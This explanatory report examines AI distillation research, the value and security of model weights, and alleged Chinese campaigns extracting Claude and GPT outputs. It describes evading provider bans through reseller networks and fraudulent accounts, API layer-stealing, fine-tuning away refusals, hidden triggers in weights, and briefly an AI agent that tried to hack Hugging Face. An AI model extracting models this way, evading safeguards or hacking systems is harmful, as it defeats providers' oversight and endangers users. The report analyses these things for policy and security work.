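So few examples can hardly have taught the student much mathematics. Hu and colleagues counted words to find out what had changed. The distilled model often wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", as R1 does, while the base model and the models trained by reinforcement learning almost never did. When the researchers blocked those words, the student's scores fell somewhat but stayed comparable, and it found other ways to express doubt or change course. The students in 2023 gained no accuracy from copying the style of ChatGPT's answers, but copying the style of R1's reasoning did raise accuracy, probably because checking a step and trying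 another approach are part of solving the problem.

The base model still needs enough knowledge to use those habits. DeepSeek trained six models on R1's answers, and their AIME scores ranged from 28.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.6% for a 32-billion-parameter one. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.0%, about the same as a Qwen model a fifth of its size. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a 0.5-billion-parameter student gained nothing from traces on 1,000 AIME questions.

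In the same paper, however, reinforcement learning did better than distillation on three easier sets of maths problems. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 93.6%, and one distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%. This mostly fits DeepSeek's table, where the distilled model leads by 26 points on the AIME but by under 3 on MATH-500. A teacher seems to help most on problems the student rarely solves alone.

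However, small differences between such scores are not very reliable. The model that averaged 93.6% scored 91.6% on MATH-500 in that paper but 68.0% in tests by Hu and colleagues, who suggest that the low score came from the model's training, which accepted only whole numbers as answers.

Neither comparison counts the cost of training R1, which is appropriate for a follower because somebody else has paid for its teacher. A more serious problem is that the student without a teacher may have been too small for reinforcement learning to work well. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gains on the AIME, and the company saw substantial gains only at 32 billion and above. The advantage of having a teacher at 32 billion parameters may therefore shrink in models as large as the ones Chinese companies now use to compete.

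### Learning to reason without a teacher

DeepSeek ran that test itself with R1-Zero, a sibling of R1 that started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and learned by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of reasoning. At each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million attempts in all. A program checked whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning in the required place. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with 72.6% for the smaller model that had learned from R1.

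R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and followed instructions poorly. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning at the start, then a larger round of supervised fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning. The finished model scored only 2 points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, a maths test, and 4 points lower on GPQA Diamond, but its score on a test of following instructions rose from 46.6% to 83.3%. The first set of examples alone lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to the set's small size. In a large model, then, example answers improved usability more than reasoning.

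R1-Zero's base model may have learned something from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it trained the base model only on web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, DeepSeek applied R1-Zero's training method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version. The release date rules out traces copied from reasoning models as the source of the gain, but not older ChatGPT answers.

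Later teams have used the approach on larger models. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trillion-parameter model from Ant Group and Renmin University that learned maths by reinforcement learning from a base model. It needed fewer attempts than a version with 104 billion parameters and reached higher peak performance. The team used distillation, but with the model as its own teacher. The model's answers had become long and repetitive after the first round of reinforcement learning, so the researchers sampled several answers to each question, kept the shortest correct one, cut the parts the model flagged as redundant, and trained the original base model on the result. They describe the final model as comparable to frontier models on seven hard maths benchmarks.

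Microsoft AI, a US company, has made the most deliberate attempt to do without a rival's outputs. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters, with 35 billion active for any one token. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, used no synthetic text at that stage, and tried to remove AI-written material from what it collected. It then trained the model, which had no prior exposure to reasoning traces, with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. This produced three specialists, one for science and maths, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, which Microsoft combined into one model.

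MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, 94.5% on AIME 2026, 87.7% on LiveCodeBench and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software. Microsoft calls it competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's mid-sized models, across many benchmarks. A developer with enough chips can evidently reach these scores without buying a rival's answers, even if Millidge is right that some traces of other models remained in the data.

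Microsoft did not train a second version of the model with a teacher, so it is unknown how much time a teacher would have saved. Microsoft AI concedes in its paper that distilled ability is "faster to acquire", but it avoided distillation because it considers such ability less steerable and less robust in long reinforcement learning runs. If that is right, a follower that distils would save time at first and lose some of it later.

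### Why the strongest model is often not the best teacher

Experiments with open models as teachers give some reason to doubt US companies' assumption that followers most want access to their newest models. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared several reasoning models by training the same student model on answers from each. The best teacher was QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model. Its students scored 1.9 points higher in code and 2.6 points higher in maths than students of DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 is the stronger model. R1 beats QwQ-32B by 9 points on a test of competitive programming, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance problems.

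A teacher's written reasoning seems to matter more than its accuracy. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trained a student model, Qwen2.5-14B, on answers from various teachers. The student learned more from teachers that reasoned explicitly, even when they were smaller or less accurate, than from larger ones that did not. Some of the weak teachers brought it close to the results of reinforcement learning at a much lower training cost. Tang and colleagues now measure how well a weaker model learns from a model's reasoning traces, and report this as a separate quality alongside accuracy.

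Compatibility between student and teacher may be part of the explanation. In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce compared the 16 tokens to which a student and its teacher each gave the highest probability at every position. The more these tokens overlapped before training, the closer the student later came to its teacher's accuracy. The researchers call this a side observation from a limited setting.

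This means a good open-weight model may teach a follower's model nearly as well as the best closed one, and the follower pays only for computing. The evidence is thin, though. The differences in OpenThoughts are 2 or 3 points, and every candidate teacher was an open model, so none of these studies compares an open teacher with the newest Claude or GPT. A weaker teacher also can't demonstrate solutions to problems it never solves, which are the ones a follower would most want a frontier model for.

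### Comparisons at equal computing cost

A student may score higher after distillation only because its training used more computing power. Gains per unit of computing power matter a great deal to Chinese developers, who have more trouble getting chips than money.

At small scale, a teacher saves data more reliably than it saves computing. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical students, one on correct labels and the other on a teacher's full probabilities. With a tenth of the training images in one standard set, the student trained on labels got 35% right and the student with a teacher got 61%. With all the images, the difference fell to about 2 points. Across their experiments, distillation matched ordinary training with roughly a third of the data. But the teacher has to process every example too, and in two of three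 set-ups with small language models, distillation used more computing than ordinary training for the same result.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and colleagues at Apple (2025) compared distillation with ordinary pretraining. They fitted formulas that predict a student's performance from the total computing budget and how it is divided between teacher and student. If the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary pretraining only up to a certain amount of computing, which grows with the size of the student. If a developer has to train the teacher too, and wants only one student from it, ordinary pretraining is generally better. A company distilling a rival's model doesn't have to train the teacher, but the formulas assume access to the teacher's output probabilities, which an API customer lacks.

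The compute needed for supervised fine-tuning depends on the length of the answers. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one large Qwen3 model answer each prompt twice, once with its reasoning mode off and once with it on. The answers with reasoning were 5 to 20 times as long as the plain ones. They trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one kind of answer or the other, and tested them on 18 benchmarks.

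Students trained on reasoning traces outscored students of the same size trained on plain answers in 28 of 40 comparisons. On open-ended maths problems, a student with 3 billion parameters trained on traces scored 55.4%, ahead of one with 14 billion trained on plain answers. When training used equal amounts of computing, plain answers usually gave better results, because a developer could train a larger student on them with the same computing. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers matched a 3-billion-parameter one trained on traces while using a fifth of the computing. At equal computing, traces became competitive only on open-ended tasks and in students with about 7 billion parameters or more. Training on plain answers first and using traces for the last quarter of the data gave much of the benefit of traces with less computing.

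Very small students could do worse when trained on traces than on plain answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 8.2% on general open-ended tasks after training on maths traces, compared with 31.8% after training on plain answers to the same questions.

Both groups of students had the same teacher, so Boizard and colleagues measure what reasoning adds to distillation, not what a student gains from having a teacher at all. The comparison at equal cost is more useful to a start-up choosing a model size than to a company like DeepSeek, which has already pretrained a large base model and can't choose a bigger one instead of using reasoning traces. For that company, the comparison at equal size is more relevant. There, the traces raised the largest student's score on open-ended maths by 21 points, which would give the company a reason to want the full traces that providers hide.

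The most thorough comparison at equal cost is the Salesforce team's study of on-policy distillation. Liu and colleagues set it against reinforcement learning on Qwen3 students with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and counted arithmetic operations. For each token in training, reinforcement learning takes about 10 operations per parameter of the student: 2 to write the token, 2 to recompute its probability and 6 to update the weights. Distillation adds 2 for every parameter of the teacher, which has to score the token. With Nₛ parameters in the student and Nₜ in the teacher:

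Reinforcement learning = 10Nₛ operations per token

On-policy distillation = 10Nₛ + 2Nₜ operations per token

A student with 4 billion parameters therefore needs 40 billion operations per token when it trains alone and 104 billion with a 32-billion-parameter teacher. To justify the extra computation, the teacher has to make each token at least 2.6 times as useful.

Outside teachers generally improved the student less than reinforcement learning did. In programming, reinforcement learning brought the 4-billion-parameter student to 46.4% correct, while the better of two outside teachers got it only to 36.7%, with about 76 times as much computing. The researchers varied nine features of the set-up, including the learning rate, the size of the student and its starting point, and reinforcement learning stayed ahead each time. The one exception came when the student trained only on maths and wrote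 one attempt per problem instead of eight. An outside teacher then improved the student more for the computing used, but that advantage disappeared in code and in mixed training.

The team also picked out the maths problems that should have favoured distillation most, those that the student failed in all 32 tries and a teacher solved more than 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning again did better than distillation on similar problems held back for testing. This result counts against the argument that a teacher matters most when the student almost always fails, but does not refute it. A teacher that only comments on the student's failed attempts never shows it a successful one, whereas purchased answers would.

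Qwen's own team, by contrast, reported that on-policy distillation gave one of its models a higher score with a tenth of the GPU hours. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because none of the differences in units, students or training recipes obviously explains a gap this large.

Distillation was efficient in one other case, when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already been through reinforcement learning. The student then reached its teacher's accuracy with a fiftieth of the computing that the teacher's own training had taken. This is no use for a single subject, since the developer already has the better model, but it can save computing when there are several. Training separate specialists in maths and code and merging them into one student took 42% less computing than reinforcement learning on both subjects together. When the team instead used a single outside teacher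 for four subjects at once, the student's accuracy fell to zero on most of them. These results support distillation as a way for a company to combine its own models, but they give little support to the idea that using a rival's model as a live teacher would help a company do more with a limited supply of chips.

### Adding a teacher to reinforcement learning

Developers now rely on reinforcement learning, so it is useful to know what a teacher adds to it. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that combines the two. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, while this method gives more credit to tokens the teacher was more likely than the student to write. If the student had a 30% chance of writing a token and the teacher would have had a 60% chance, the token gets a weight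 of 2. The method then rescales the weights within each answer so that their geometric mean is 1. It does not use the teacher's probabilities in failed attempts, because extra weight there would penalise the student for writing tokens the teacher favours. Removing this last rule lowered one student's score by almost 9 points.

The main teacher was a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters that had been through further reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on ten maths tests.

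| Student | Before training | On-policy distillation | Reinforcement learning | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.7 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 40.0 |

Reinforcement learning alone raised the three students' scores by 11.1, 4.9 and 5.2 points, and adding the teacher raised them by another 1.6, 1.7 and 3.1. The largest student matched its teacher, which is twice its size. Summing the two training losses did worse than reinforcement learning alone for two of the three students, so the gain depends on how a developer combines the teacher's guidance with reinforcement learning.

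These figures are consistent with Lambert and Millidge's view that reinforcement learning now produces most of the gains, but probably understate what teachers contribute overall. The third student had learned from R1 before the experiment, so its starting score of 31.7 includes an earlier gain from distillation. Like on-policy distillation, the method needs the teacher's probabilities, so a follower could use it only with an open-weight teacher.

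### How far small experiments apply to frontier models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities, even from closed models. The experiments make that plausible, but they use models far from the frontier and measure accuracy and computing rather than time saved.

In the direct comparisons between training with and without a teacher, the students had at most 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero had 671 billion and recent Chinese models have a trillion or more. Reinforcement learning works better in larger models, so the 26-point gain on the AIME from R1's answers probably overstates what a leading Chinese developer would gain. The developer's model would also be much closer to its teacher in ability than a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was to R1.

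Other features of the experiments may make them understate the value of a teacher. Nearly all of them test maths and code, where a program can check the answer, so a model can learn from its own attempts. DeepSeek found no reliable automatic score for tasks such as writing, so it relied on human-written examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. A teacher may help more with such tasks. Most of the experiments also introduce the teacher's text only after pretraining. Millidge thinks reasoning data helps most when a developer mixes it in during the later phases of pretraining, but a small laboratory can rarely afford to test that.

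Almost all the teachers in these experiments are open models such as R1 and Qwen3, because researchers need cheap answers, full reasoning traces and often the teacher's token probabilities. Public experiments therefore provide little evidence of what a company gains by distilling a closed model that is better than any open one, which is what Anthropic and OpenAI accuse their rivals of doing.

No one can convert points on a test directly into months of research. Suppose a team's model scores 47% without a teacher and 73% with one. If the team could have closed that gap by running the same training on a larger base model it already had, the teacher saved it a few weeks. If it would have had to invent a better training method first, the teacher may have saved it a year. To measure the time saved, a developer would have to give two equal teams the same large base model and the same chips, let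 only one use a rival's outputs, and record when each reached the same level. No public experiment has done this.

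## What a follower gains from having the weights

A follower with the leader's weights has a copy of the finished model. It can skip training its own model on the leader's answers, which it would have to do if it had only the answers.

### The whole capability at once

Weights hold the results of every training stage, including pretraining, which training on a model's outputs cannot replace. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists only two things a thief would still need: the computing power to run the model, and its architecture, meaning the way its layers fit together. An expert might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The copy would then match the original on every subject, including those the follower would never have thought to ask about.

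The follower can also train the copy further, with reinforcement learning starting from the leader's success rate on hard problems. Distillation becomes easier too. The follower can read the teacher's full probabilities for any text, which makes on-policy distillation possible, and can start the student as a copy of the teacher, which avoids the mismatch that makes a rival's model hard to learn from. Easier distillation is probably a smaller gain than having the model itself, because a company that already has the best model would distil it mainly to get a cheaper version or to merge several specialist models.

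Safeguards are also much weaker once somebody else has the weights. A provider screens customers and filters requests on its own servers, and it trains the model to refuse some requests. The screening and filters don't apply to a copy running elsewhere, and its new owner can weaken the refusals by fine-tuning it. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect gives Lambert an example of what provider controls can block. After an AI agent tried to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the company tried to use GPT and Claude to analyse the attempt. The models' guardrails blocked the work, so Hugging Face used GLM, a weaker open-weight model.

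Finally, a follower that steals weights could get a model that the leader doesn't sell, and whose outputs it therefore couldn't buy. Brand expects companies to withhold more of their strongest models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of its hacking ability.

### What the files leave out

The weights are the product of training and contain no record of how the developer did it. *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, points out that the weights do not reveal the full pretraining data, how the developer filtered it, or whether someone planted a hidden behaviour that only a rare trigger would set off. They also do not show which experiments failed.

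Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can learn details of its architecture. The published files for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, specify 93 layers and 896 "experts" (blocks of weights that the model uses selectively), according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Moonshot described its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts weights during training) in a separate blog post and promised more detail on training in a technical report, whereas someone who stole a model's weights would get the files without such explanations.

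*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's later study of know-how (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes weights, which give an attacker a capability it can use immediately, from know-how, which gives it "the capacity to build frontier AI". Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots much more useful. Someone who stole the idea before its publication would have gained no model, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

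A stolen model also loses value quickly. Brand says new versions of GPT and Claude now appear about every six weeks. Equivalent models also become cheaper to build. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. On that trend, a developer could train a model equal to the stolen one a year later with about a third of the computing the original took.

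A group that cannot pretrain a large model would still gain more from the weights than from know-how it could not apply. A company that can pretrain one, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, would match its rival for one generation if it had the weights, but would then have to build the next generation by itself.

### Running a model with about 3 trillion parameters

The leading US companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K3 shows what running a very large one takes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. The other weights still have to be in memory, because the next token may need them. The memory for the weights alone is:

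Memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in 4 bits each. Storing all of them that way would take 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the real files at 1,561 gigabytes. They are larger because the format adds a scaling factor for every 32 weights and Moonshot keeps some parts, including the attention layers, at higher precision. The table compares this with other precisions, using Nvidia's H200 chip, which has 141 gigabytes of memory.

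| Storage | Memory for the weights | H200 chips needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits throughout | 1.4 TB | 10 |
| K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 12 |
| 8 bits throughout | 2.8 TB | 20 |
| 16 bits throughout | 5.6 TB | 40 |

These are minimums, because the chips also need room for the text the model is working on. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes running the model on two machines with eight chips each. The weights took about 103 gigabytes per chip, leaving about 38 for everything else. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on one machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

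That is a small amount of hardware for a frontier developer. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train V3, a much smaller model. Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year, at a discounted rate for machines that the cloud company can reclaim. Serving many customers takes more hardware. Moonshot recommends systems with at least 64 chips, according to SemiAnalysis.

Fine-tuning takes more memory than running the model. A common method that trains every weight needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight itself, the adjustment to it and the optimiser's running averages. For K3 that comes to about 45 terabytes, the memory of more than 300 H200s. Methods that need less memory keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones.

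The software can be harder to get than the chips. Most language models store data on every earlier token, and serving programs save time by reusing that data when two requests begin with the same text. K3 instead keeps a fixed-size summary in 69 of its 93 layers and overwrites it at each token, so the vLLM team had to redesign its system to save copies of the summary at selected points. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), about a competing program, reports that the design breaks most of the assumptions in serving software.

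Both teams had their software ready on the day Moonshot published the weights. Brand says developers of open models now give such partners the weights and the necessary changes in advance. Even so, Lambert thought K3's size might add a month before people could fine-tune it and use it at scale. A thief would have no help from the developer and, unless it also stole the serving software, might have to write it from scratch. This would probably delay a capable company by weeks or months, which is still short compared with the time it takes to build the model.

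### Building on weights that others publish

Taking a closed model's weights could break trade secret law and perhaps export controls, but many companies get much of the same benefit legally from open-weight models. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets anyone run, fine-tune and sell versions of the model, with some conditions. Companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. Purely internal use is exempt.

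Western companies use Chinese weights heavily. Sequoia Capital cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. The figure counts adapted models, including small experiments, so it does not measure how much business depends on Qwen. Lambert says companies fine-tuning models for valuable specialised tasks have mostly used Qwen and GLM. He expects that a fine-tuned K3 could match the leading closed models in many narrow fields.

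Others train their own models on the outputs of open ones. Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company pretrained the 975-billion-parameter model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that data from Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 went into the final training phase. Thinking Machines specifies that it used answers from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, for the first round of supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. That round took a small fraction of the computing, and most of the remaining post-training computing went to reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts.

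Inkling ended up roughly level with Kimi K2.5. In the company's own comparison, Inkling scored 54.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 87.2% on GPQA Diamond, while K2.5 scored 50.7% and 87.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro. This fits Lambert's view that distilled data mainly starts the process, though nobody outside the company can tell how long Inkling would have taken without that data. Inkling also benefited from published know-how, since part of its architecture largely follows DeepSeek-V3.

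Sequoia objects that US developers can legally learn from Kimi but not from GPT or Claude, whose providers restrict such use. Sequoia invests in start-ups that would benefit from easier access. If Chinese companies did distil American models covertly, some of the gain may now be returning to US companies through Chinese open weights. Nobody has measured how much of the gain remains after two rounds of training. Sequoia also warns that depending on Chinese releases is risky. A company can keep the weights it has downloaded, but its products would fall behind if the releases stopped. Sequoia's essay cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models.

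### How weights leak, and how well companies protect them

Outsiders have not obtained a model's full weights by querying it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two older OpenAI models through the API for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. They did not recover the other layers, which hold most of what a model has learned.

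Whole models have leaked in other ways. By 2024, RAND had counted one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, Meta to approved researchers and Mistral to early customers, so neither leak shows that hackers can break into a leading developer and take its best model.

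RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five security levels to describe how hard such a theft should be. Each level adds measures to those of the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Staff log in with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
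| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Apart from copies in use, weights stay on a network with no outside connection |

The SL4 limit on output works because weights are so large. Copying K3's files would take about 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, but 18 days if hardware capped the flow at one megabyte a second, which would give the company much longer to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits very useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

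In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the highest levels, with some thinking SL3 measures would stop every attacker and others thinking no system could seriously hinder a determined major state. The first revision of a detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in May 2026.

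It is hard to tell which security level today's developers meet because they do not say, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker adds that some researchers still keep weights on their own laptops, although the practice is declining. A company that allows this does not meet even SL2. There is little public evidence that the developer of a leading US model could stop Chinese state hackers if they made stealing its weights a top priority.

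Know-how is harder still to protect. The 2026 RAND study, which drew on a workshop with 20 experts, found that careless conversations and recruited insiders are a serious risk whatever the attacker's technical skill. A valuable idea may fit into a few sentences, so a cap on data transfer would not stop it from leaking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing research so that few people know all of it. At the highest levels of security, this would mean isolated buildings, limits on travel and no remote work. Those restrictions would also slow the research that keeps a leader ahead.

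## What companies and governments report about covert distillation

US companies and agencies mostly accuse Chinese developers of copying models' outputs, not of stealing weights. Their accusations have become much more specific since January 2025, but nearly all the published numbers come from Anthropic, which counted requests to its own models.

### The disclosures in order

OpenAI voiced suspicions about DeepSeek in January 2025, soon after R1's release. It told Fortune (2025) that it had worked with Microsoft to identify attempts to distil its models and had cut off the accounts behind them, but declined to give details when the magazine asked for evidence against DeepSeek. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the House select committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil its models and those of other US laboratories, according to Defense One's *China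 has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models*. Google also reported an attack on Gemini that month, which Lawfare puts at 100,000 queries.

Anthropic published the first detailed count on 23 February 2026. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's reply), through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In a June letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory. Reuters reported on the letter in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). The table gives Anthropic's counts. Its description of the Alibaba campaign's targets comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba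 of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in long tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
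| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning in long tasks |

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its February attributions. It relied on IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Anthropic traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

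By then the US government had also begun making accusations. A White House memo in April 2026 named no company, but a State Department cable soon named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop its new model, Kimi K3. Johnson (2026) noted in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew.

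The broadest accusation came on 8 September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The joint advisory adds StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies Anthropic had named. For each company, it lists US models and the skills the company wanted from them. StepFun, for example, allegedly used nine Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding of its Step 4 model. The agencies describe the overall volume only as billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies do not allege that the government directed them.

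### Resellers and "transfer stations"

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and says the developers reached Claude through commercial resellers. The agencies call these resellers "transfer stations", the term used in the Chinese trade. A transfer station holds accounts with US providers, passes its customers' requests through them and returns the answers, so the provider sees the reseller's accounts but not the customer who wrote the request. According to Anthropic, one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that the company banned.

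Other traffic went through cloud companies and legitimate services that offer many models in one place and may not pass on customer details. The agencies also describe developers who bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, so the answers cost less than they would have at API prices.

These arrangements make the counts harder to interpret. Anthropic says resellers mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so anyone counting exchanges has to separate the two. Many people in China presumably use a reseller because they want Claude's help with their work. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that a relay's presence does not prove that all its customers are distilling.

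The Alibaba figures show why a provider has to look for patterns across accounts. The campaign's 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days average about 640,000 a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which a programmer using Claude could easily send. Anthropic says it recognises distillation when near-identical requests, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

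### How the companies and Beijing have replied

The accused companies have said little. Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, denied the distillation accusations in an interview with Chinese state media shortly before Kratsios's post, according to Egypt Independent. Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment on the post. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and none of the six companies replied to The Next Web's questions about the September advisory.

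DeepSeek's fullest account of its methods is its paper on R1, which it revised for peer review at *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek added details about its training data in response to the reviewers. In the paper, DeepSeek attributes the model's reasoning to reinforcement learning.

The Chinese government has responded more forcefully. On 27 July, a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called the US claims baseless and a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson also pointed to the very short time between US and Chinese releases and to fields where Chinese models lead. In September, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

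US companies do train on Chinese models' outputs, as the ministry says. Thinking Machines did so with Kimi K2.5, but it did not need false accounts because Moonshot had published the model's weights for others to use. The ministry did not address the alleged fraud.

Its argument from timing is weaker than it sounds. A short gap between a US release and a Chinese one makes it less likely that the Chinese company copied that US model, but the company could still have copied the previous one.

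### What the counts leave out

A count of exchanges measures how often somebody used a model but doesn't show what they did with the answers. A developer might train on them, but it might also use Claude to write software or compare Claude's answers with those of its own model. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development as well as for distillation. Both uses would break Anthropic's rules and could help MiniMax.

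Even the volume of text is uncertain, because neither Anthropic nor the agencies say how long the exchanges were. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, the four companies took about 45 billion tokens from Claude, and if they averaged 25,000, more than a trillion. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would mean that Alibaba alone took between 288 billion and 720 billion. That would be 2% to 4% of the 18 trillion tokens that, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, Alibaba used to pretrain its older Qwen2.5-72B model. Anthropic charges $25 per million output tokens for older Opus models, so Alibaba's tokens would have cost $7 million to $18 million if all of them were output.

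The volume of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a distiller gains from them. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, training on 920 answers from R1 raised a student model's score on a competition maths exam by 44 points. In the Berkeley experiments of 2023, adding more ChatGPT text did not improve accuracy. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are the smallest total in Anthropic's list, but these results suggest they could have been enough to start a model on a new kind of task. Lambert argues in his essay on how distillation is used today that so few samples were more probably used to initialise an internal model or run a small training experiment.

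The scale and sophistication of the campaigns are good evidence that the companies badly wanted the data, and MiniMax's switch within a day also suggests this. But scale and sophistication don't establish that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development, as the agencies infer. To know that, an outsider would need to compare distillation with everything else the companies did, including pretraining, building environments and running reinforcement learning, which the counts don't cover.

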